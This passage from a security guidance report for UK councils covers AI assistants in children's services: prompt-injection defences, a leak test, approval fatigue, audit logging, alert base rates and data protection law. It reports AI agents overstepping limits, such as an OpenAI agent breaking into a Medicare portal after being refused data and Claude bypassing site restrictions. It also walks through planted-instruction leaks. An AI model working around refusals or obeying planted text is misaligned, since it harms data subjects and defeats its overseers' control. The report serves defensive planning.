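| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the records can't influence the model | The agent can do nothing that is not on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Outside text can't add a call | The plan can't adapt, and outside text can still alter the content of a planned email |
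| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | A hostile document affects only its own result | Restricted answers lose detail |
| Dual model | A planner has the tools but never sees outside text, and a reader sees the text but has no tools | Outside text can't give the planner instructions | The reader's output may be false, and some tasks become impossible |
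| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the readers | Outside text can't change the program | The planner has to foresee the whole task |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes the final answer | Hostile wording in the request can't shape that answer | The answer may fit the question less well |

Map-reduce suits the 140 planning objections. A separate model reads each objection and returns only codes for its grounds, such as traffic or loss of light, and ordinary software counts the codes. The hidden paragraph in the neighbour's objection could cause that objection to be miscoded, but it couldn't affect the other 139 or give access to the officer's mailbox. The officer would miss any argument that has no code, so someone still has to read the objections.

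In the basic version of plan-then-execute, an attacker can't add an email but may be able to influence what a planned one contains or where it goes. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, prevents this with a component that checks the details of each call against the user's request. Without this component, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, including at least one on each of the eight models. The component was not the main reason the agents did poorly, since the complete system finished only 25.6% of its tasks even without attacks.

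CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the university ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of code then execute. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A planner model reads the officer's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an outside document, the interpreter passes the document to a reader model that has no tools. It stores the reader's answer with a tag that records where the answer came from, and the planner never sees it.
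4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the organisation's policies.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks any email that would share a confidential document with someone who has no right to see it. The policy works even if a deceived reader supplied the recipient's address.

A social worker might ask such an assistant to send a school the date of the next review meeting. The planner writes a program that looks up the date and the school's email address in the case system, then sends the email. If the school's last message contains a planted request for the foster carers' address, the planner never reads it, and the program has no line that fetches the carers' address.

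The social worker might instead ask the assistant to deal with the head teacher's email. The planner can't plan this task, because the details of what needs doing are only in the email, which it can't read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* identifies such tasks as ones that the split between planner and reader can't handle. They are common in councils and include every FOI request.

The split also doesn't stop the reader from being deceived. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a reader that drafts a reply can include any sensitive data it holds, even if it has no tools. It should therefore receive only the incoming message and facts that the recipient is allowed to know. CaMeL's policies can catch some of the remaining leaks, but the council or its supplier has to write a policy for each kind of record, and a mistake in a policy can let confidential data through.

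### Five set-ups in one test

In August 2026, Rahman and Kim ran the same test on several of these defences. They asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent had an invented secret, which it was told to protect, and a tool that could send data to a web address. Some pages contained a planted request for the secret. The agent chose one action, and the researchers counted a leak if it tried to send the secret to an unapproved address. The tool only recorded these attempts, so no data was sent.

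The defences were compared on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, against attacks that made the leak look like a routine part of the task.

| Defence | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Channel separation: the page arrives in its own marked input | 38.8% |
| Trained resistance: SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Destination list | 0% |
| Planner-reader split | 0% |

With the planner-reader split, the agent still summarised clean pages properly in nine of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 60% and 98%. The task was also easy for a split, because the plan did not depend on the page's content. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL's developers reported much larger losses on tasks where the plan did depend on the content.

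Both designs had zero leaks because of how they work. The destination list blocks every unapproved address, and a leak in this test means sending the secret to one. In the split design, the reader never holds the secret. The experiment confirms that the researchers built both correctly, but a correct build could hardly have produced any other result. Their major advantage over a filter is that their results don't depend on which attacks the tester chose.

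SecAlign works against the attacks it was built for. In a separate check with a standard attack, the undefended model obeyed the attack all 20 times and the SecAlign model never did. This resistance did not carry over to differently worded attacks on an agent with tools, a use which its developers had not trained it for.

Channel separation and SecAlign both did worse than no defence, but Rahman and Kim decline to rank the three because they consider the gap of 17.6 points to be within the variation between identical runs, which they put at about 13 points. This reasoning is weak, since 17.6 is more than 13. The two runs they cite also differ by only 8 points, with 51 and 64 leaks in 160 attempts, a difference of 13 leaks. Still, they ran each set-up only once, on 80 attacks, which is too little to conclude that marking outside text makes an agent less safe.

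The test has other limits. A real agent takes many steps, and could leak a secret in pieces or try again after a refusal. The model was small and dated from 2024. The secret was a made-up code with no legitimate use in the task, whereas a child's address must be shared with some people and not others. Finished products may also be safer than the models inside them. When the researchers tried similar pages on ChatGPT, none of 48 attempts worked, though the underlying model had leaked up to 100% of the time when they used it directly. They could not tell why.

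A council can list the destinations for referrals in advance, because they go to a few known agencies, but it can't do so for a housing inbox that has to answer anyone who writes.

### Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

A filter looks for hostile text, so it can't help when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes what happened, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal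 program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

The direct harm appears to have been small. According to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that it accessed personal information. But nobody had planted an instruction or asked the agent to break in. It was doing an ordinary research task and found another way to the data when the normal route failed.

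In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

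Because of the last of those behaviours, the software that enforces a council's destination list has to check where a request finally ends up, as well as the address the agent first writes. The sensitive form shows a risk to councils too, since they receive forms as well as send them. Another organisation's agent could file a false report about a child without anyone intending it.

Both companies responded by limiting what their agents could reach. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, gave its agents stored copies of web pages, and increased its monitoring. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Both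 companies removed access even though they can retrain their own models, which a council can't do.

These cases show that a capable agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. Suppose a social worker asks an agent to find a family's new address and the housing system denies access. If the agent also has a service account that can open the benefits system, it might look there instead, even with no hostile text involved. The cases don't show how often an office assistant would behave like this, because the OpenAI agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product and Anthropic's cases came from testing and internal use.

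The rule about dropping privileges takes effect only when the assistant reads an outsider's text, so it has no effect in a session that contains only the officer's request. Read-only access, destination lists and narrow access to records therefore have to apply all the time.

### Approval prompts and habit

Asking a person to approve each consequential action seems to solve most of these problems. For example, an officer can review an email before the agent sends it and stop it, whether the fault lies in a planted instruction or in the agent's own behaviour.

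An officer's approval protects private data better when it covers an exact message than when it covers use of the email tool. Dongol compares these two designs. If the agent asks to use the tool, the officer agrees with a harmless reply in mind, but a planted instruction can use that permission to send private data first. The software then blocks the real reply because the agent has used up the permission. If the agent asks to send an exact message, the software lets through only the text that the officer saw. An attacker who could time the messages precisely might still learn whether a secret was identical to the approved reply, but this hardly matters for a council.

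Requiring staff to approve the exact text of each message works only if they read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant person can miss data hidden in a message. Nearly every approval request an officer sees will be for something harmless. After a few hundred, the officer will click "approve" out of habit and have no reason to check a harmful message more carefully.

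The volume of prompts makes this worse. If an assistant asks each of ten social workers for approval 40 times a day, and each prompt takes 20 seconds to read properly, the team spends two hours and 13 minutes a day reading prompts. People under pressure will save that time by not reading them. If the assistant asks only before it sends something outside the council, changes a record or makes a referral, each person might get three prompts a day, which would take the whole team ten minutes.

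Internal email can't carry data out of the council, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against exempting it as well, because a deceived assistant could ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or to ignore an alert. A council might accept that risk for meeting invitations but not for messages to the people who control access to its systems.

The approval prompt should show the officer the details to check: the full text, the recipient's name as it appears in the case system and the records that the assistant used. Ordinary software should assemble these details, because a manipulated model could generate a description that makes its action look routine. Approval works less well away from a desk, because reviewing a long letter by voice between home visits is much harder than reading it on a screen.

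### The children's services team's routes, recounted

The earlier restrictions left ten of the team's 20 routes open. Data could still leave through email and through links in saved files, and two more limits address both channels.

| Set-up | Inbound × outbound | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 5 × 4 = 20 | Nothing |
| Stored web pages, read-only shared folder, social workers send referrals | 5 × 2 = 10 | Live web look-ups, automatic referrals and automatic file sharing |
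| The assistant also stops saving files | 5 × 1 = 5 | Finished Word and PDF reports |
| The assistant also drafts emails but can't send them | 5 × 0 = 0 | Automatic replies and reminders |

The zero means no known route works without a person's help. All five inbound channels are still open, so planted text from any of them can shape a draft that a social worker then sends. The zero holds only if the supplier has closed the outbound channels a council can't see for itself, such as images in answers and the code interpreter.

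The council can reduce the harm from a careless approval by letting the assistant read only the open case and address drafts only to people recorded on it. A mistake then exposes only one family, and a stranger can't receive a draft by email. The worst remaining outcome is an email that gives a foster home's address to a parent who must not have it, since that parent may be someone the assistant is allowed to email. The safest course is to keep placement addresses out of the assistant and let social workers look them up in the case system.

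The team could try to restore automatic emails by running a second assistant that sends messages but never reads outside text. But internal records can also contain outside text. A social worker's case note may quote a parent's email, and a meeting transcript consists largely of other people's words. The second assistant would be safe only if the system tracked where each passage originally came from, as CaMeL does with its tags, and few case systems are likely to record this.

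Staff could still use an assistant to find things in a long file, summarise them and draft, which is most of what they use it for. Many times a day, they would have to do without small conveniences, such as automatic reminders to the school or reports that arrive as finished documents. Losing these would create another security risk if it pushed staff back towards a public chatbot.

Limiting the assistant to one case is inconvenient and can also hide links between families. A social worker may need to know that a man who has just moved in with one family also appears in another family's file, but an assistant that can read only the open case cannot find that link. The team can still find it with an ordinary database search by name that returns only case numbers. The search doesn't use a model, so planted text can't manipulate it.

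## Logging, detection and response

Even if the children's services assistant can only draft emails, a record could still leak if a social worker sends a draft that wrongly includes it, or if the supplier has overlooked another way for data to leave the system. The council would then have to find out what the assistant read, what prompted it and where the data went. Most of the evidence comes from the audit log, which lists who or what read, changed or sent data, and when. The council can't create that evidence afterwards, so it has to decide what to log before it connects the assistant.

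### What it takes to reconstruct one disclosure

Suppose the team had kept its original design, in which the assistant could send email by itself. A social worker asks for a summary of the morning's messages about a child's review meeting, and one of those messages contains planted text.

| Time | What happens | In a log of questions and answers? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The social worker asks for the summary | Yes |
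| 09:14:03 | The assistant retrieves four emails, one of them from an unfamiliar outside address | No |
| 09:14:06 | It searches the case system and opens the child's placement record | No |
| 09:14:09 | It emails the foster carers' address to the unfamiliar sender | No |
| 09:14:12 | It answers that the meeting is on Tuesday at two | Yes |

An investigator who read only the first and last lines would see a sensible question and a correct answer. Nothing in those lines would connect the chat to the leak, and the council might suspect the social worker.

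To reconstruct the disclosure, an investigator needs:

- the user, and the account the assistant signed in with if it was a different one
- the question and the answer in full, including any links and image addresses
- every passage the model read, and who was allowed to open it at that moment
- each tool call with its details and result, including calls that failed
- each outside address that the assistant, the officer's browser or the supplier's servers contacted
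- the versions of the model, its standing instructions and its settings

Investigators need to know which permissions applied at the time of an incident because people change them afterwards. If a manager finds that the placement record was open to all staff and corrects the access list before an investigator checks it, the investigator will find nothing wrong with the list and may blame the search filter instead.

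Repeating a prompt is a poor substitute for a log of what the assistant did. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, warns that agents may act differently even when prompts look identical. Without a record of the version numbers, the investigator also can't tell whether the retest used the same model.

The log also needs to include the exact text the model received. Microsoft (2026) describes an invented case in which an analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article, and an attacker has hidden an instruction after the # sign in the link. Browsers don't send the part of a link after the # sign to the website, so a log of web traffic would not contain the instruction.

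### What Copilot's audit records contain

Copilot creates an audit record for each interaction if the organisation has turned on auditing. The fields Microsoft lists include the user, the time, the app, the plugins, and the model's name and version. The record also includes the name and sensitivity label of each file or email Copilot tried to access, and whether the access succeeded or a policy blocked it. Copying or exporting an answer creates a separate type of record, according to Microsoft's training material.

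This covers much of what an investigator needs. The listed fields identify the file and its label, but they omit the passage, who could open the file at the time, and the addresses the browser contacted while displaying the answer. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the data went to such addresses.

One log field marks any file or email in which Microsoft's software detected planted instructions. An attack that the detector misses would presumably leave the field at "false". The EchoLeak and ReLeak emails both got past Microsoft's filter.

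The audit log does not hold the text of questions and answers, which stays in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that an investigator has to retrieve it from there with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting evidence in legal cases. Another Microsoft page describes prompts and responses as "captured in the unified audit log", which could lead a council to expect the text there, but TechInformed quotes a contradictory statement from Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigators. A council should therefore plan to search both the log and the mailbox. The event table that security staff normally query also lacks the text, as Lepakshi (2025) acknowledges in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*.

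Investigators can also miss a file by looking in the wrong field of a log record. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from December 2023 in which someone used Copilot inside a Word document. The list of accessed resources is empty, and the document appears only in a separate field for context.

### Gaps that outsiders found

In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log naming it. Users could cause this by phrasing the request a certain way, but it also happened by accident. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same fault a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, but told Korman that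 it did not plan to inform customers.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports an independent test in which the repaired log named the files. The repair could not fill in entries that were already missing, so a Copilot log from before the repair can't prove that nobody used Copilot to read a particular file.

A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the log omitted four kinds of change to an agent. Someone with editing rights could have opened the agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log, published the new version and questioned it from outside. The conversations would have left no Copilot record either, because that record requires a signed-in user. Microsoft repaired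 the logging by 5 October, but Datadog later found two of the four kinds intermittently missing again. Logging of those two was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

Datadog and Pistachio both sell products that monitor such activity, so they have a reason to look for gaps. But Microsoft fixed both gaps, which confirms that they existed.

Microsoft warns that the data its Agent 365 service receives from other suppliers' agents depends on what the developer chooses to send. But Microsoft says one of its own agents records the name, input and output of every tool call and each human decision to approve or reject an action. A council can ask for the same logging before it buys an agent, then test it by asking the agent about an invented file and looking for an entry in the log.

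### What the NCSC advises councils to watch

In the NCSC post, David C recommends working out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what they would want from it and what normal use looks like. The organisation should then log enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed calls may reveal the attack early.

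For example, the children's services assistant might try to search all 900 cases while summarising an email, and the case system might refuse. One refusal means little, but if the assistant makes the same refused request in three sessions that have only an email from one sender in common, someone should read that email.

An attacker can do some of this refining on their own copy of the assistant. But they can't easily reproduce the council's case system or its list of approved destinations, so their first attempts on the real system may still fail. Refusals can also reveal an agent that is exceeding its instructions without an attacker. OpenAI's agent failed to get data from one Australian agency before it broke into the Medicare portal.

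The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice recommends logging and monitoring agents as part of ordinary security work and making every action traceable to a specific system or user, CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. An agent that signs in with a shared service account does not meet that recommendation.

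Reading the logs is harder than collecting them. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, and that much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. It recommends recording the results of tool calls in a form people can read.

### One real alert in 450

Most councils would rely on software to pick out suspicious activity. Suppose staff make 40,000 queries a day, one of which is a real attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal queries. On an average day:

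real alerts = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 39,999 × 0.01 ≈ 400

share of alerts that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 400) ≈ 0.22%

About one alert in 450 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts take more than 33 hours, which is full-time work for at least four people. A council with two security officers might check 40 alerts between other jobs. If they picked these at random, they would have about a 9% chance of finding that day's attack. They would also soon learn that alerts are nearly always false, much as officers learn to click "approve" automatically.

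Catching every attack would hardly help, because only about one alert in 400 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that to one in 45. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal query in 44,000. One attack a day is also a high assumption. If the council faced one a year, its staff would have to check about 146,000 false alarms that year, and there would be a 90% chance that the detector flagged the real attack.

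The warning signs in Copilot's own records have the same weakness. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook advises checking when one user generates more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but Microsoft warns that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same pattern. The rule would also miss EchoLeak, which needed only one question. Following the playbook requires several Microsoft security products, and a small council may not have them all.

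Combining signals works better. Suppose a second, independent signal also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal queries. If the software raises an alert only when both signals agree, false alarms fall to about four a day and one alert in six is real, although the pair catches only 81% of attacks. In practice, signals are rarely independent. For example, a long and unusual question from a solicitor might well set off both.

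### Fixed rules and decoy records

A fixed rule raises an alert on a specific event that should almost never happen. For the children's services team, this could be the assistant trying to contact an address that isn't on the approved list, or to open a case other than the one on the social worker's screen. Such rules need few resources to run, and the officer can see from the alert what to check. But somebody has to foresee each kind of event, and ordinary work produces exceptions, such as when a social worker covering for a sick colleague opens unfamiliar cases all week.

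A decoy record is an invented file that no one has a reason to open. Dragos used the same idea when it planted unused login keys in prompts. A decoy can expose new kinds of attack because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording. It can also expose staff who open records out of curiosity.

Decoys work best against someone who opens many files. If the team added 20 decoys to its 900 cases, a thief who opened 100 files at random would have about a 90% chance of opening at least one decoy, while one who opened 12 would have only a 23% chance. Someone looking for one particular family would probably never open a decoy.

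AI assistants make decoys less reliable, because a similarity search may retrieve an invented file in answer to an innocent question about damp or school attendance. The decoy therefore needs a subject that real questions seldom resemble, which also makes it less attractive to a thief. If the decoy is an invented child in a live case system, a social worker could try to arrange a visit, and the child would appear in the council's statistics. A safer decoy is a document outside the case system, such as a list of placement addresses, none of them real, in a folder the assistant can search.

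A small team should probably start with a few fixed rules and one or two decoys, and use a general detector mainly to help sort the resulting alerts. This setup can miss quiet, targeted theft, which the team may discover only when somebody reports a concern.

### Herefordshire: 490 records in four days

Colleagues suspected that a new employee in Herefordshire council's Children and Young People directorate had accessed a referral without authorisation, so the council checked what else the employee had opened. Over four days, the employee had opened approximately 490 records and downloaded 94 documents, according to the ICO's *Herefordshire employee handed suspended sentence for illegally accessing personal information* (2026). These included medical records and social workers' reports about the employee's relatives and families the employee knew.

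The employee used ordinary access to the council's systems, not an AI assistant, and pleaded guilty under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In July 2026 the court sentenced the employee to two months in prison, suspended for a year, and 120 hours of unpaid work.

A record-level log can show which account opened a file, when it did so, and which documents it downloaded. Comparing the log with a worker's caseload shows which files the worker had no reason to open. The log can't show who was using the account or what they did with the documents afterwards.

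Good logs also don't guarantee early detection. Spread over four working days, 490 records is about 16 an hour, which a threshold of 50 an hour would probably miss. The decoys would probably have missed it too, since the employee was looking for people they knew. The ICO's *Former social services council employee fined for unlawfully accessing sensitive personal data* (2023) reports that a family intervention officer at St Helens looked at 145 people's records over nine months in 2019 before an internal audit established the extent of it. That is about one person every two days, which is far too slow for any rule based on volume to catch.

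An assistant would make both cases harder to investigate. Suppose a social worker asks it 40 questions a day and it reads five files for each. In four days, that worker's account would show 800 legitimate file reads, and prying on the scale of the Herefordshire case could go unnoticed among them. An honest officer could also come under suspicion because the assistant had read a neighbour's file that the officer never saw.

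Pistachio points out that when Copilot reads a file for a user, the log contains a Copilot event instead of the ordinary file-access event. Korman thinks this is right, since the user didn't open the file. But an auditor who searches only for file-access events would miss an employee who asked Copilot for a summary of the file.

If the connector uses a service account, the case system's log records that account as the reader of every file the model reads, so investigators need a separate log from the assistant to tell which employee asked which question. Logs are far more useful if they distinguish between files the model read, files it cited in its answer and files the employee then opened.

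### The log as a confidential record

A log detailed enough for an investigation also contains much of the information a thief would want. If each of the 40,000 daily queries adds ten kilobytes of text, the log will reach 72 gigabytes after 180 days. Storing it is cheap, but it would gather passages from child protection, housing and benefit files in one place, outside the access lists of the systems they came from.

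Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that showing prompt text to every administrator who can read the audit log would be a major privacy violation, and that an intruder with an administrator's account could harvest the text. Splunk sells log analysis software, so it has no obvious reason to argue for logging less. Microsoft reduces this risk by keeping prompt text separate from the audit log, and it requires a specific viewer role to read prompts and responses in its monitoring tool. But an audit record without the text can still reveal confidential information, because it contains file names, and staff often name files after children.

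The council should give very few people access to the full text of logged conversations, record each time they read it, and require a reason. The logs should be stored where the assistant can neither change nor search them. Otherwise, an assistant compromised by prompt injection could delete the record of its actions, or an officer's innocent question could bring up someone else's conversation. Full logs also contain any planted instructions word for word, so an analyst who asks another AI tool to summarise them exposes that tool to the same attack.

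Deciding how long to keep logs is difficult because investigators may need old entries, while data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs, favours short retention periods. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Blueprint for Secure Cloud* notes that Australia's security manual recommends keeping certain kinds of log for at least seven years, while other Australian guidance bases the period on risk.

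By default, Copilot's audit records last 180 days. Microsoft keeps SharePoint and email audit records for a year by default if the user has one of its more expensive licences, but not Copilot records. The record of an officer opening a file directly may therefore last twice as long as the record of an officer asking Copilot about it. If St Helens had kept its logs for only 180 days, an audit at the end of the nine months would have missed the first three. A council with the right licences can set a longer period, but the change does not apply to records already in the log.

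In 2025 a customer asked Microsoft how capturing prompts fits with data minimisation under European data protection law. Microsoft listed ways to delete the text manually or automatically, but the council must first decide what to delete. One reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for perhaps 90 days and to keep, for a year or more, a log of who used the assistant and which records it read, with the option to suspend deletion of both as soon as an incident begins. If the council discovered an attack after the full text had been deleted, it would lose the exact wording, though the hostile email might still be in someone's mailbox.

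Detailed logs can also increase what a council has to hand over in a legal case. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that if Copilot consulted a file for an answer, even briefly, the other side might demand that file.

### The order of response

The IT team should first contain the leak by disconnecting the assistant from its tools and from the records. Closing the chat is not enough, as one of the ReLeak attacks showed. The team should also cancel the assistant's login credentials, including those of any service account, but leave the mailboxes and the online form working so that reports about children still arrive. According to CIR Magazine, the NCSC's interim advice is that organisations should keep an emergency shutdown for agents. Officers need to know who can use it outside office hours, and they need to practise using it to find out whether it works.

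Next, the team should preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up, by exporting the audit records, saving the original hostile message and noting the current model version and settings. A legal hold on the user's mailbox keeps the questions and answers, but davidrobbins warns that it does not cover Copilot's stored memories or Copilot Pages (documents stored in SharePoint). Investigators have to copy the memories separately, or they may lose the best evidence of memory poisoning.

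The team can then establish what the assistant read. Microsoft (2026) recommends checking first who used the assistant, when and through which service, then which files were involved, and only then the alerts. This order suits a council because the most sophisticated attacks may not have triggered any alerts. The team should treat everything the model read in the affected sessions as possibly leaked or, if the log is incomplete, everything the account could open.

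The search must also cover other staff, because the attacker may have sent the same email to the whole department. It must cover other days too, because an instruction planted in the assistant's memory can cause a leak days later. When investigators search Copilot conversations by keyword, an optional setting adds the messages from 12 hours before and after each match. That window is too short to link an instruction stored on Monday to a leak on Thursday.

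After that, the team removes the planted text from every place the assistant can find it, including mailboxes, shared folders, transcripts, saved web pages and the search index. The team also has to clear stored memories, which remain after someone deletes the conversation, and check files the assistant created during the attack, since one may contain a link that sends data out. Before reconnecting the assistant, someone should ask it about the planted text and confirm from the log that it retrieves nothing.

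Notification comes last in this order but can't wait for the other steps to finish. The legal deadline for telling the ICO may pass while investigators are still reading logs, and warning the people in danger is more urgent than telling the regulator. If the assistant read the placement record, the council should telephone the foster carers that day, even if it can't yet prove that the address was leaked.

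## Legal duties, procurement and oversight before a system is connected

After a leak, the ICO can ask what the council knew about the risk before it connected the assistant. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the council is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The supplier is normally its processor, which may use the data only on the council's instructions. Using an agent doesn't move the controller's responsibility to the supplier. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said of agents in October 2026 that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

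### What the law requires

A council must establish its lawful basis before it processes any personal data. For children's services this is normally the "public task" basis in Article 6 of the UK GDPR, supported by child protection law. Consent would rarely work, because a parent under investigation cannot freely refuse. An assistant that helps with the same job doesn't necessarily need a new basis. East Sussex County Council tells residents that it processes their data with Copilot under the basis already given in its privacy notices. But the public task basis covers only processing that is necessary for the task, and it is hard to argue that an assistant needs to search 900 cases to help a social worker who has 12.

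Health, ethnicity, religion and sex life are among the special categories of data. A council also needs a condition from Article 9 to process them, and for social care most of the details are in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Similar extra rules apply to criminal allegations. A foster carer's address is in none of these categories, but leaking it may do more harm than leaking a diagnosis. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide for English councils, therefore recommends considering extra protection for other sensitive data, such as social care records.

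Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and what is technically possible. A breach does not prove that the council broke this rule. However, a council that had read the NCSC's warnings and still let an assistant search every case and send emails to anyone would struggle to argue that its security was appropriate.

Article 28 requires a written contract with the supplier. Besides the retention terms discussed earlier, the contract must require the supplier to follow the council's instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. A supplier that uses the text for its own purposes, such as training models, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis.

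When processing is likely to put people at high risk, the council must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks and how the council will reduce them. The ICO considers deploying agents very likely to meet this threshold, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The council must complete the assessment before processing starts and should have senior management sign it off, according to *Governance and accountability in AI*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit. If the council can't sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

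The main data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in early 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. They left the duties on security, contracts, impact assessments and breach notification essentially as they were. The Act created a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers safeguarding vulnerable people, but public authorities can't use it to perform their own tasks. It also requires organisations to acknowledge complaints about their use of personal data within 30 days.

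The Act relaxed the rules on significant decisions that software makes alone, but kept tighter limits on decisions based on special category data, which most social care decisions involve. A drafting assistant does not formally make decisions, but the Local Government Association warns that if staff do not monitor and challenge what an AI system produces, the council may in effect be making solely automated decisions. An officer who approves drafts out of habit can therefore create legal as well as security problems.

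### The 72-hour deadline

Under Article 33, a council must report a personal data breach to the ICO without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours include weekends, so if the children's services team becomes aware of a leak at 4pm on a Friday, the deadline is 4pm on Monday. The council may send the details in stages if it hasn't finished investigating by then.

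When the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the council to tell them without undue delay. The council must record every breach, including those it does not report. Unauthorised access inside the council can be a breach too, so if an assistant shows a parking officer a child protection file, that incident belongs in the record even if no data left the council.

A supplier that discovers a breach must tell the council without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed deadline. If the supplier takes a week, the council's 72-hour reporting period will generally start only when it is told, so the council may meet its deadline even though the families affected have lost seven days. A contract can fix this by requiring the supplier to notify the council within, say, 24 hours.

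### An impact assessment for the children's services team

The Local Government Association groups its data protection questions under six headings. The team could apply them to its original design, in which the assistant searches all 900 cases and can send email.

**Why and how will the team use AI?** The social workers want to find facts in long files, summarise them and draft letters. The team should check which of these tasks takes up their time, and whether a simpler tool would do. If staff mostly want to know which cases mention a certain name, an ordinary database search is enough.

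The team should record what data the assistant can reach, whom it concerns and where it comes from. If each case names eight people, the assistant can reach records on up to 7,200 people. A neighbour who reported a concern in confidence would not expect the report to appear in an answer about something else. The team should also draw a data-flow diagram that includes the five inbound and four outbound channels and every company that handles the text. It should state how often the assistant makes mistakes, since an invented allegation in a summary could be unfair to a parent.

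The council should involve its data protection officer from the start. It should also seek the views of the people in the records, or of their representatives, unless this would be disproportionate or impractical. Writing to 900 families might cause alarm, but the council could talk to foster carers, care leavers and a domestic abuse charity.

**Is the processing necessary and proportionate?** Each social worker handles one case at a time, so the assistant can do nearly all its work with access to only the open case. Letting it send emails, instead of drafting them for the social worker to send, saves one click. Neither searching beyond the open case nor sending emails automatically is easy to justify.

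Risk assessments often multiply likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 5. A meeting invitation that often goes to the wrong colleague scores 5 × 1 = 5. A violent parent learning a foster home's address, which is very unlikely, scores 1 × 5 = 5. The second risk matters more despite the equal score, so the team should decide separately on any risk with a severity of 5. David C treats the potential impact of prompt injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. In this design, the attacker could read 900 families' files and email them to anyone.

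The limits described earlier reduce the risk by restricting the assistant to the open case and to drafting, and by keeping placement addresses out of it. The team then scores the risks again. It also has to reopen the assessment when the product changes. *New guide to procurement, implementation and ongoing use of AI-based technologies*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which helped write the councils' guide, points out that a supplier may add AI features during a contract.

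### Evidence for narrowing or refusing

The NCSC's test for using a language model is whether the system's security can tolerate the remaining risk. The NCSC gives no numerical threshold, so each council has to set its own.

Suppose the team would accept at most a 1% chance a year that an outsider obtains a placement address through the assistant, and expects 20 hostile messages a year. These figures are invented. If each message had the same independent chance p of success, the team would need:

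1 − (1 − p)²⁰ ≤ 0.01, so p ≤ about 0.05%

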